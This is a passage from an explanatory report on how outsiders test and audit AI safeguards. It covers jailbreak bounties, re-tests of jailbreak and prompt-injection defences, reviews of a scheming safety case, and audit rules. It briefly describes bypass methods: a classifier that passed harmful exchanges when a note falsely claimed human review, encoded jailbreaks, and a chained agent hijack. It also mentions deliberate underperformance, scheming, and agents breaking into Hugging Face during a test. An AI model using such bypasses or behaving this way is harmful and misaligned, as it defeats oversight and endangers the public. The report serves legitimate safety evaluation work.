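| Anthropic, invited | Before the classifiers went into use | 183 people | 10 | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, open, February 2025 | Before the classifiers went into use | 339 people | 8 | $20,000 | One universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, from July 2025 | After | Vetted applicants | 10 | $25,000 | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, from September 2025 | After | Vetted applicants | 10 | $25,000 | None |
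| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, from April 2026 | Apparently after | Vetted applicants | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | Not stated | Vetted applicants | Not stated | $50,000 | None |

OpenAI chooses who may take part and makes them sign a non-disclosure agreement. For the three earlier bounties, it specified that the agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. These bounties are therefore closer to appointed review than to public review, even though OpenAI advertises them publicly. OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of participants or the outcome for any of these bounties.

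### What an unclaimed prize proves

None of the 183 participants in Anthropic's first trial won the prize for a universal jailbreak. If each future attacker has the same chance of success as each participant did, that chance is below about 1.6% with 95% confidence, because 0.984¹⁸³ is roughly 0.05. At a rate of 1.6%, a thousand such attackers could still produce about sixteen universal jailbreaks.

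In the second trial, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak. If that was the true rate, a group of 183, the size of the first trial, would find none 58% of the time. The two systems differed, so the comparison is rough, but it could easily have been luck that no one found one in the first trial.

The size of the prize also matters. If someone had won the $15,000, it would have come to about $5 for each hour participants worked. The AI-driven search that broke HAWK cost about $100,000, twice OpenAI's highest bounty. A well-funded attacker can spend far more than a contestant and has no reason to share the result.

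Some capable people never enter bounties. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) quote a researcher who was reluctant to sign an NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

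An unclaimed prize is useful evidence if the organiser publishes how many people tried, with what access and for how long. Anthropic published most of this. Outsiders can't tell whether somebody won one of OpenAI's prizes and had to keep quiet about it. If nobody did, they can't tell whether that was because the safeguards were strong or because few people tried.

### Re-tests of published defences

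Academics also invent defences and usually publish them with favourable test results. Several teams have since attacked these defences, and their results show how reliable the original tests were.

The older studies deal with adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier mislabels them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had accepted that year. They defeated six completely and one partly. The other two defences trained the classifier on attack examples. With one of these, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, the classifier still labelled 47% of the altered images correctly, and the attacks did not disprove its published claims. With the other, the classifier labelled only 15% correctly, even though the alterations were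 smaller.

Researchers responded by testing their defences harder. In 2017 almost none used adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then substantially weakened all thirteen defences they had selected from leading conferences, in most cases until the defended classifier did no better than an ordinary one. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas and reported their results for every one.

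In the latest of the three studies, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences that are meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email). The defences included special prompts, extra training, separate filters and hidden checks. Most were originally reported to let almost no attacks through, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against one, the success rate rose from 2% with a standard set of attacks to 96% with theirs.

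| Year of re-test | Defences re-examined | Defeated wholly or partly | Held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 2020 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 2025 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 32 | 2 |

For comparison, attackers broke 48% of the entries in NIST's post-quantum competition over about six years. The two figures aren't equivalent, because the 34 defences weren't a random sample and cryptographers judge a break against a stated amount of work. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to beat. They accept that filters are worth having, because filters stop some unsophisticated attackers.

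They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On some of the same tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time. This fits Anderson's point that different testers find different flaws.

One of the twelve defences relied on a hidden prompt, which allowed a rare measurement of how much secrecy helps. Attacks succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker had the paper and the code, and 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, so hiding the design prevented only a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

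#### Why authors overrate their own defences

The researchers whose defenses were broken don't seem to have been dishonest. All thirteen teams in the 2020 study shared their code. Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team before publishing. One did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

Part of the problem is that security is what Saltzer and Schroeder called a negative requirement, meaning that no attack may succeed. An author who tries several attacks on their own defense and sees them all fail has a publishable result and little reason to look for an attack that works, whereas a rival could publish by finding one.

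Authors also tend to test their defences with existing attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tests several defences that their authors had tried only against the attacks available at the time. Nasr and colleagues found that many authors reuse fixed collections of old jailbreaks. A defence trained on similar examples will do well on such a collection, even if it would fail against new attacks. In the 2020 study, some authors had reused an adaptive attack that worked on another defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues partly blame earlier papers on attacks, including some by members of their own team, for showing only the final, successful version and not how the attackers arrived at it.

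An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence's strength. Many automated attacks make a small change, measure whether it helped, and continue in the direction that looks best. Seven of the nine defences in the 2018 study made this measurement useless, sometimes by accident. The attacks then failed, and the defences' developers mistook that for security. The classifiers still made mistakes, which a search with better guidance found.

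A stronger attack won't expose every error, because some can be noticed only by checking how the evaluation worked. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a defence's apparent benefit was statistically significant in three of four cases or in none, depending on which text the defence could read during scoring. The attack, prompts and judge were the same each time.

#### Defences that held

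*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the defences that have survived adaptive attacks and finds that all have serious limitations. Training on attack examples works, but it makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, is hard to apply to large models, and doesn't protect against other types of attack. Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but it typically covers only some of the changes that are too small for a person to notice.

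A more hopeful result comes from Progent, a defence that works outside the model and limits which actions an AI agent may take, whatever the model has read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an independent re-test, found that even adaptive attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. The result is preliminary because the sample size was three and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Other researchers have found that Progent can block legitimate actions.

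### A contest on image watermarks

A watermark contest can define a successful attack more precisely than a jailbreak contest, because a detector either recognises the mark or doesn't. The NeurIPS conference hosted one in 2024 called Erasing the Invisible. Contestants had to remove watermarks from images without spoiling the pictures. They had some information about the watermarking method in one track and none in the other.

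*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) explains the scoring. The organisers set the detector to give a false alarm on one unwatermarked image in a thousand, then counted how many watermarked images it still recognised. A second score combined several measures of damage to the images. Contestants could check their scores only five times a day in each track, which limited how much they could learn by trial and error.

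The watermarks did badly. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the entry placed fifth out of 65 removed the StegaStamp watermark, which had been public since 2020, from all 150 test images with little loss of quality. Four entries ranked higher, so one exceptional attacker can't explain the result. The leading teams published their methods, which OpenAI's secrecy rules would have prevented, so designers of new watermarks can test against them.

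### The suspension of Fable 5

The trials and bounties mostly looked for universal jailbreaks. But Claude Fable 5 was taken off the market in June 2026 because of a flaw in its safeguards that Anthropic described as narrow. Amazon's researchers had reported the flaw.

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the day of the suspension. According to the statement, the company, the US and UK governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. The US government's order arrived at 5:21 pm on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the model and contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from officials.

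Anthropic's account of the evidence changed. On June 12 it wrote that the technique had identified a few minor software vulnerabilities, all already known. On June 30 it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic still called the finding minor, but its first account had left out the exploit code, the detail most likely to worry an official.

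Anthropic mainly argued that the technique had got only as far as its safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past them gains nothing dangerous. It had made this margin wider for Fable 5 than ever before. The government evidently judged the danger differently.

The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it interrupts harmless programming work more often. Users lost access to the model for nineteen days over the old safeguards, yet Anthropic reports that government testers who examined the old and new safeguards considered both extraordinarily strong.

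Anthropic complained that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. That is probably right, given how the published defences fared. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Testing for narrow jailbreaks before launch and publishing their severity would have given officials something to compare Amazon's finding with, though it would not have prevented the finding.

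### Reporting a flaw

Most researchers can't get the government's attention the way Amazon could. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Researchers who look for flaws in AI safeguards take a legal risk, because trying to get harmful answers usually violates a developer's terms of use. Many companies promise not to take legal action against people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, an arrangement called a safe harbour. These promises may not cover jailbreaks, which companies often exclude from their security programmes.

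*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour, and a way to pass reports to every affected company, since one jailbreak often works on several models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave called for similar changes in August 2026. They accept that a researcher should keep a dangerous technique secret until the developer has fixed it. But they want NDAs to let researchers warn governments and other developers before the fix, and describe their work in general terms afterwards. They also want developers to publish how they grade severity and allow appeals to an independent expert. The two would benefit from these changes, but their account of the existing programmes is specific enough to check.

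| Request | What developers had adopted by August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A channel open to anyone | Anthropic, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. For biological and chemical dangers, Anthropic and OpenAI accept only approved applicants. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. |
| Freedom to publish after a fix | Anthropic's cyber channel, once the researcher and company agree on timing. The biology programmes require consent. |
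| Public grading rules | A severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from Anthropic and its partners |
| Permission to warn other developers | Anthropic's cyber channel |

Anthropic opened its cyber channel only after the suspension. The Record calls it a bug bounty, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it pays nothing. They think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about hacking than about biological weapons. Another possible reason is that a leaked biological technique would do more lasting harm than one that finds software flaws.

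Google has argued that disclosure programmes are unsuited to jailbreaks because fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in under three weeks supports their claim, although it dealt with only one technique. Legal risk may be another, less public reason for developers to discourage reports, since a record that a company knew about a flaw could help someone later harmed by it to sue.

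In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, notify all affected developers at once and set a deadline for publication. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done much of this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the same centre, though developers don't have to respond to the reports.

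## Appointed reviewers with confidential access

People who enter a bounty usually see only a model's replies. Developers give a few chosen outsiders access to much more, such as internal documents, unreleased models and the staff who built them. In return, these reviewers accept limits on what they may publish, so the public gets their conclusions without much of the evidence, as it did from the panel that examined Skipjack.

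### Why developers choose appointed review

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as how it trains its models, is commercially sensitive. It prefers to give outsiders deep access and have them publish reasoned conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the details take an expert to interpret. Companies in other industries already show confidential records to financial auditors and prospective buyers on similar terms.

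A competitor who learned a developer's secret algorithms could save a lot of computing power. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Developers also have reason to worry about leaks, because every outsider who holds their secrets is another target for thieves. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive (*Updates*).

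### What each access level allows

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes four levels of access to a model. The table adds access to documents and staff, which matters as much as access to the model when reviewers assess a safety mechanism.

| Access | What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer can find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Queries and replies | Whether attacks get past the safeguards |
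| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Whether certain hidden triggers change the model's behaviour, or whether it leaks training data |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model without copying its weights | Nearly everything that the weights would show |
| White-box | The weights | How the model represents and processes information, as far as current methods can tell |
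| Documents and staff | Designs, logs, incident reports and interviews | Whether the developer uses the mechanism as it claims |

Slightly more access can greatly reduce the number of queries a reviewer needs. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question half the time. A reviewer who sees only the answers can estimate that rate with a standard error of five percentage points after 100 queries, while one who also sees the model's probabilities gets the exact rate from a single query.

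Reviewers also benefit from a version of the model without safeguards. If the protected model fails to explain how to make a poison, the safeguard may have worked or the model may lack the information. The reviewer can tell which by giving both versions the same request.

Even the weights don't show whether a company's monitoring covers every server, or what its staff do when an alarm goes off. To find out, reviewers need access to staff as well as documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Written questions can help too. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model and the test conditions. According to METR's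 *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

### What each side needs to hide

Reviewers also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test then measures very little. The developer usually runs the servers, so it can record every question. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous to circulate.

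Bucknall and colleagues define the difficulty with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap. P_E and R_M are the same sets with the roles reversed, and the problem is mutual if both pairs overlap:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator needs to know exactly which version of a model it is testing, because the developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more permissive one. The developer may not want to reveal how its versions differ. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it, though the evaluator would still need proof that customers get the version with that identifier. The hash in Audrey Tang's proposal would provide that proof.

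Protecting the evaluator is harder. A developer that gets a bad result will want to see the questions to check the grading and fix the fault. Once it has trained on them, a better score may mean only that the model has learned those questions, just as defences trained on old jailbreaks do well against those jailbreaks. Bucknall and colleagues found that existing arrangements rarely protect evaluators, and they suggest using cryptography and secure hardware. In principle, a sealed region of a processor could run a secret model on secret questions and release only the score. Reviewers of a safeguard can also hold back some of their attacks for the re-test.

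### A review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and DeepMind's tests suggested that it lacked these abilities.

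*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six examined this argument. The reviewers came from a volunteer-style taskforce at Arcadia Impact, City St George's, University of London, and the non-profit SaferAI, and each worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind did not appoint them or give them confidential material, but it clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on their draft. Their review therefore shows how much outsiders can learn from a published argument and where they need more information.

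#### How the team worked

Each member first read the safety case alone and noted concerns, so that nobody's opinion would steer the others. The team then checked the scope and logic of the argument, sketched the system it seemed to describe, and worked out four ways in which the model could lead to severe harm. Two members went through every step looking for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the conclusion if left unresolved. Each took one branch of the argument, and then they criticised each other's work. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case did not justify deployment.

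To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. As an invented example, suppose a model without stealth would fail a test 95% of the time, and a model with stealth would fail 50% of the time, because it hides the ability or the test doesn't suit it. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks stealth by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, which turns an even chance into about 66%. Barrett and colleagues declined to publish their own estimates because they were too subjective. The two members who did this found it a useful discipline but couldn't use the results directly.

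#### What they found

Many of the gaps were in how DeepMind described its claims. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They didn't know whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

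The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm. DeepMind had concluded from this that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers cited two failures in which nobody had to hide anything. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes after installing bad code. The CrowdStrike example is a good one, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm.

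The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The model might also have underperformed on purpose, which DeepMind had not ruled out. The reviewers added that safety-critical industries often have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which testing from the outside can't establish. If that means one failure per billion trials, a tester would need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is that low, which would take 95 years at one trial per second.

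This is a severe standard for what may have been an exploratory paper. The reviewers acknowledge that they applied the rules for a deployment decision. They also acknowledge that they set out to show the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural bias towards their own argument. They still praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument. With closer contact, they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing documents instead of spending weeks reconstructing them.

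#### What they want developers to publish

Barrett and colleagues want developers to publish the structure of a safety case's argument, its assumptions, limits and thresholds, and at least part of the evidence. Developers should also state which decision the safety case supports and what would invalidate it, such as a new version of the model. They can reasonably withhold network layouts, the workings of sensitive monitors, security settings and their own test materials. But they should disclose that the withheld evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Readers of the public version would then know which steps they had to take on trust.

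### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute have had some of the deepest access to safeguards. Anthropic gave their testers prototypes, documents and live classifier scores, so they could study a filter much as a cryptanalyst studies a published cipher. They found, for example, that an early classifier let harmful exchanges through if someone added a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed them. Anthropic patched that flaw, but it restructured its safeguards in response to a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them.

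OpenAI published a similar account in September 2025. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and attacked it again after release. It found two security flaws that looked harmless at first because of other protections. CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent and could then take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, some of which it could switch off, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

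These results support giving testers deep access, since testers who can remove one layer of protection can find faults that the layer would otherwise hide. They provide less evidence of how strong the repaired safeguards are. Most of the public detail comes from the companies, which describe work over several months but don't appear to have published the hours spent or the attacks that failed. Some of the work also took place after launch, when users were already exposed to the faults the testers found.

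### METR's reviews of risk reports

A risk report is a developer's own written assessment of the dangers its models pose. METR reviewed five of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. For the earliest review, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

METR's May 2026 review shows why reviewers should check the evidence as well as the conclusion. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of employees who used the model, which had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with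 the conclusion based on the report alone. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what changed in response to the criticism. But the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does not address whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence out of the public report.

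METR could compare the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 report with a private one. Brinsa's commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes one difference. The public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

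Most of this work concerns what models can do, or a developer's reasoning about it. METR came closer to reviewing a mechanism when it attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026. Later that year, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises found several new vulnerabilities. A public bounty could not easily have found them, because outsiders have no access to a company's internal agents.

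### The frontier AI auditing proposal

So far, developers have negotiated each of these reviews separately. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a standard system of audits for the most capable models and the companies that make them. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company because an effective classifier does little good if thieves can steal the model or managers ignore warnings.

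The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mainly assess a particular system. This matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all developers of frontier models. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. At AAL-3, auditors would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

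An audit would also state the conditions under which its findings hold, and it would lapse automatically once those conditions were no longer met. New releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews, and automated checks would monitor for smaller changes between reviews. These measures would address the problem illustrated by Swiss Post's certificate, that a system can change after it has been inspected. Another body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

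Several of the proposal's 48 contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably gain work from it. That is not a reason to reject the proposal, since few other people know the subject as well. But it makes the supervising body more important, because auditors who set their own standards could choose ones that suit them.

### Embedded evaluators

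Testing a finished model shortly before its release may be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and hopes to become such an evaluator itself.

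On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators who would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would match the promise, though NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes him only as interested. A few days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture.

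METR's team has had the most extensive access. By October 15, six of its employees had company computers, office space and internal tools at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Not seeing the architecture could affect their review of safeguards such as Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's internal activity. Anthropic has set up three tiers of evaluators.

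| Tier | Access | Publication | Who is in it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | Nobody announced |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

OpenAI does not appear to have published comparable terms. The three-week test of its monitoring was a fixed-term project rather than an ongoing review by a standing team.

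Critics doubt that embedded evaluators will stay impartial. Chiodo expects them to make friends with the staff they are supposed to criticise, and the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people above all, and they can hardly get it without spending time with staff. Rotating the evaluators could limit the danger. Brundage and colleagues suggest another safeguard, a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor.

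Working from inside the company may also affect the results. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to be more cautious with apparent employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator with an employee's account might see slightly more cautious behaviour than customers do, so it would be sensible to repeat some tests from an ordinary account.

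### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence from the company they examine. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' daily work better than their appointment, because regulators choose the bank examiners, whereas Anthropic itself chose METR.

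#### Money and selection

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research. METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, have made METR less dependent on developers than most evaluators are. But donors can't provide access to unreleased models, so a developer could still punish an unwelcome report by not inviting METR back.

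Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest, because it already had a business relationship with a different part of Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to companies. When NPR asked about this, Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't mention the conflict, and Anthropic did not reply. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which requires them to answer questions about such conflicts and about their working conditions. Readers who know about a conflict can discount a favourable report, but the evaluator still has an incentive to write one. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts, to stop companies from shopping around for lenient auditors. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

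#### Control over publication

Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A source told the agency that Anthropic had since become more open. METR had proposed its own terms the day before Anthropic's announcement, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Under the terms Anthropic announced, it can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

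For its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't check whether METR chose the right one.

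Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speed-up would show others how to go faster and so increase the risk that worried METR. The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A second evaluator could test METR's judgement without revealing the redacted details by reading the same evidence under the same conditions and publishing its own interpretation.

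McCandlish also stressed that this assessment was separate from the embedded team's work. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, which is broader than the embedded team's terms. But Amodei's original proposal for the team allowed Anthropic to redact proprietary information, which could cover much of the same material. Whether the team's terms are narrower in practice will depend on how Anthropic applies them. Other reviews have needed far fewer redactions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of them had redacted anything else important to its conclusions.

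#### Power to delay a launch

None of the terms reported so far lets an evaluator delay a release. For SecureBio's test of Astra, OpenAI agreed to five business days, although an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty, according to the AEF-1 standard. SecureBio narrowed its plans to fit and then got only four days. It could disclose the shortened schedule but couldn't make OpenAI wait. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

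Embedded evaluators should have more time, because they can follow a model through its development. They might also persuade managers to postpone a launch, especially if they could publish a critical report. But a published warning can come too late to affect the launch decision. METR's finding that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by July 15 became public on November 5, almost four months later.

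An evaluator that dislikes a developer's terms can refuse, but the developer may then choose someone less demanding. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

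## Laws and industry agreements on outside review

American law is a small step towards the compulsory evaluations that Kokotajlo wants. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether a company followed the law and its own safety policy, which is different from testing a classifier by attacking it before deployment. The strongest commitment to outside testing before release is in a voluntary European code of practice.

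### What each instrument requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws based on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws place their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new model.

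These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping control. Classifiers that block questions about weapons are clearly relevant to these risks, but most watermarks are not, because a faked photograph would rarely cause that much harm in any of these ways.

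| Instrument | Who is covered | What is reviewed | Outside review before deployment? | Who reviews | What is published | What follows a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Model and risk reduction | Not required; internal tests are enough | The developer; the European Commission can also test | No safety results | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model |
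| EU code of practice | Developers that sign | Model and risk reduction | Yes, with exceptions | Evaluators the developer appoints | A summary, if needed | No penalty of its own |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Company practice | No; yearly audit from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | Redacted audit report | Penalty up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Company practice and model risks | No | The developer | Framework and transparency reports | Penalty up to $1 million |
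| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | Company practice and model risks | No | The developer; the state reviews frameworks | Framework and transparency reports | Penalty up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state designation | Models or systems, if a developer asks | No | Designated auditors | Criteria for designation | Auditor can lose its designation |
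| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling certain AI audits | Company controls required by state law | No | Registered auditors | Register of auditors | Removal from the register |
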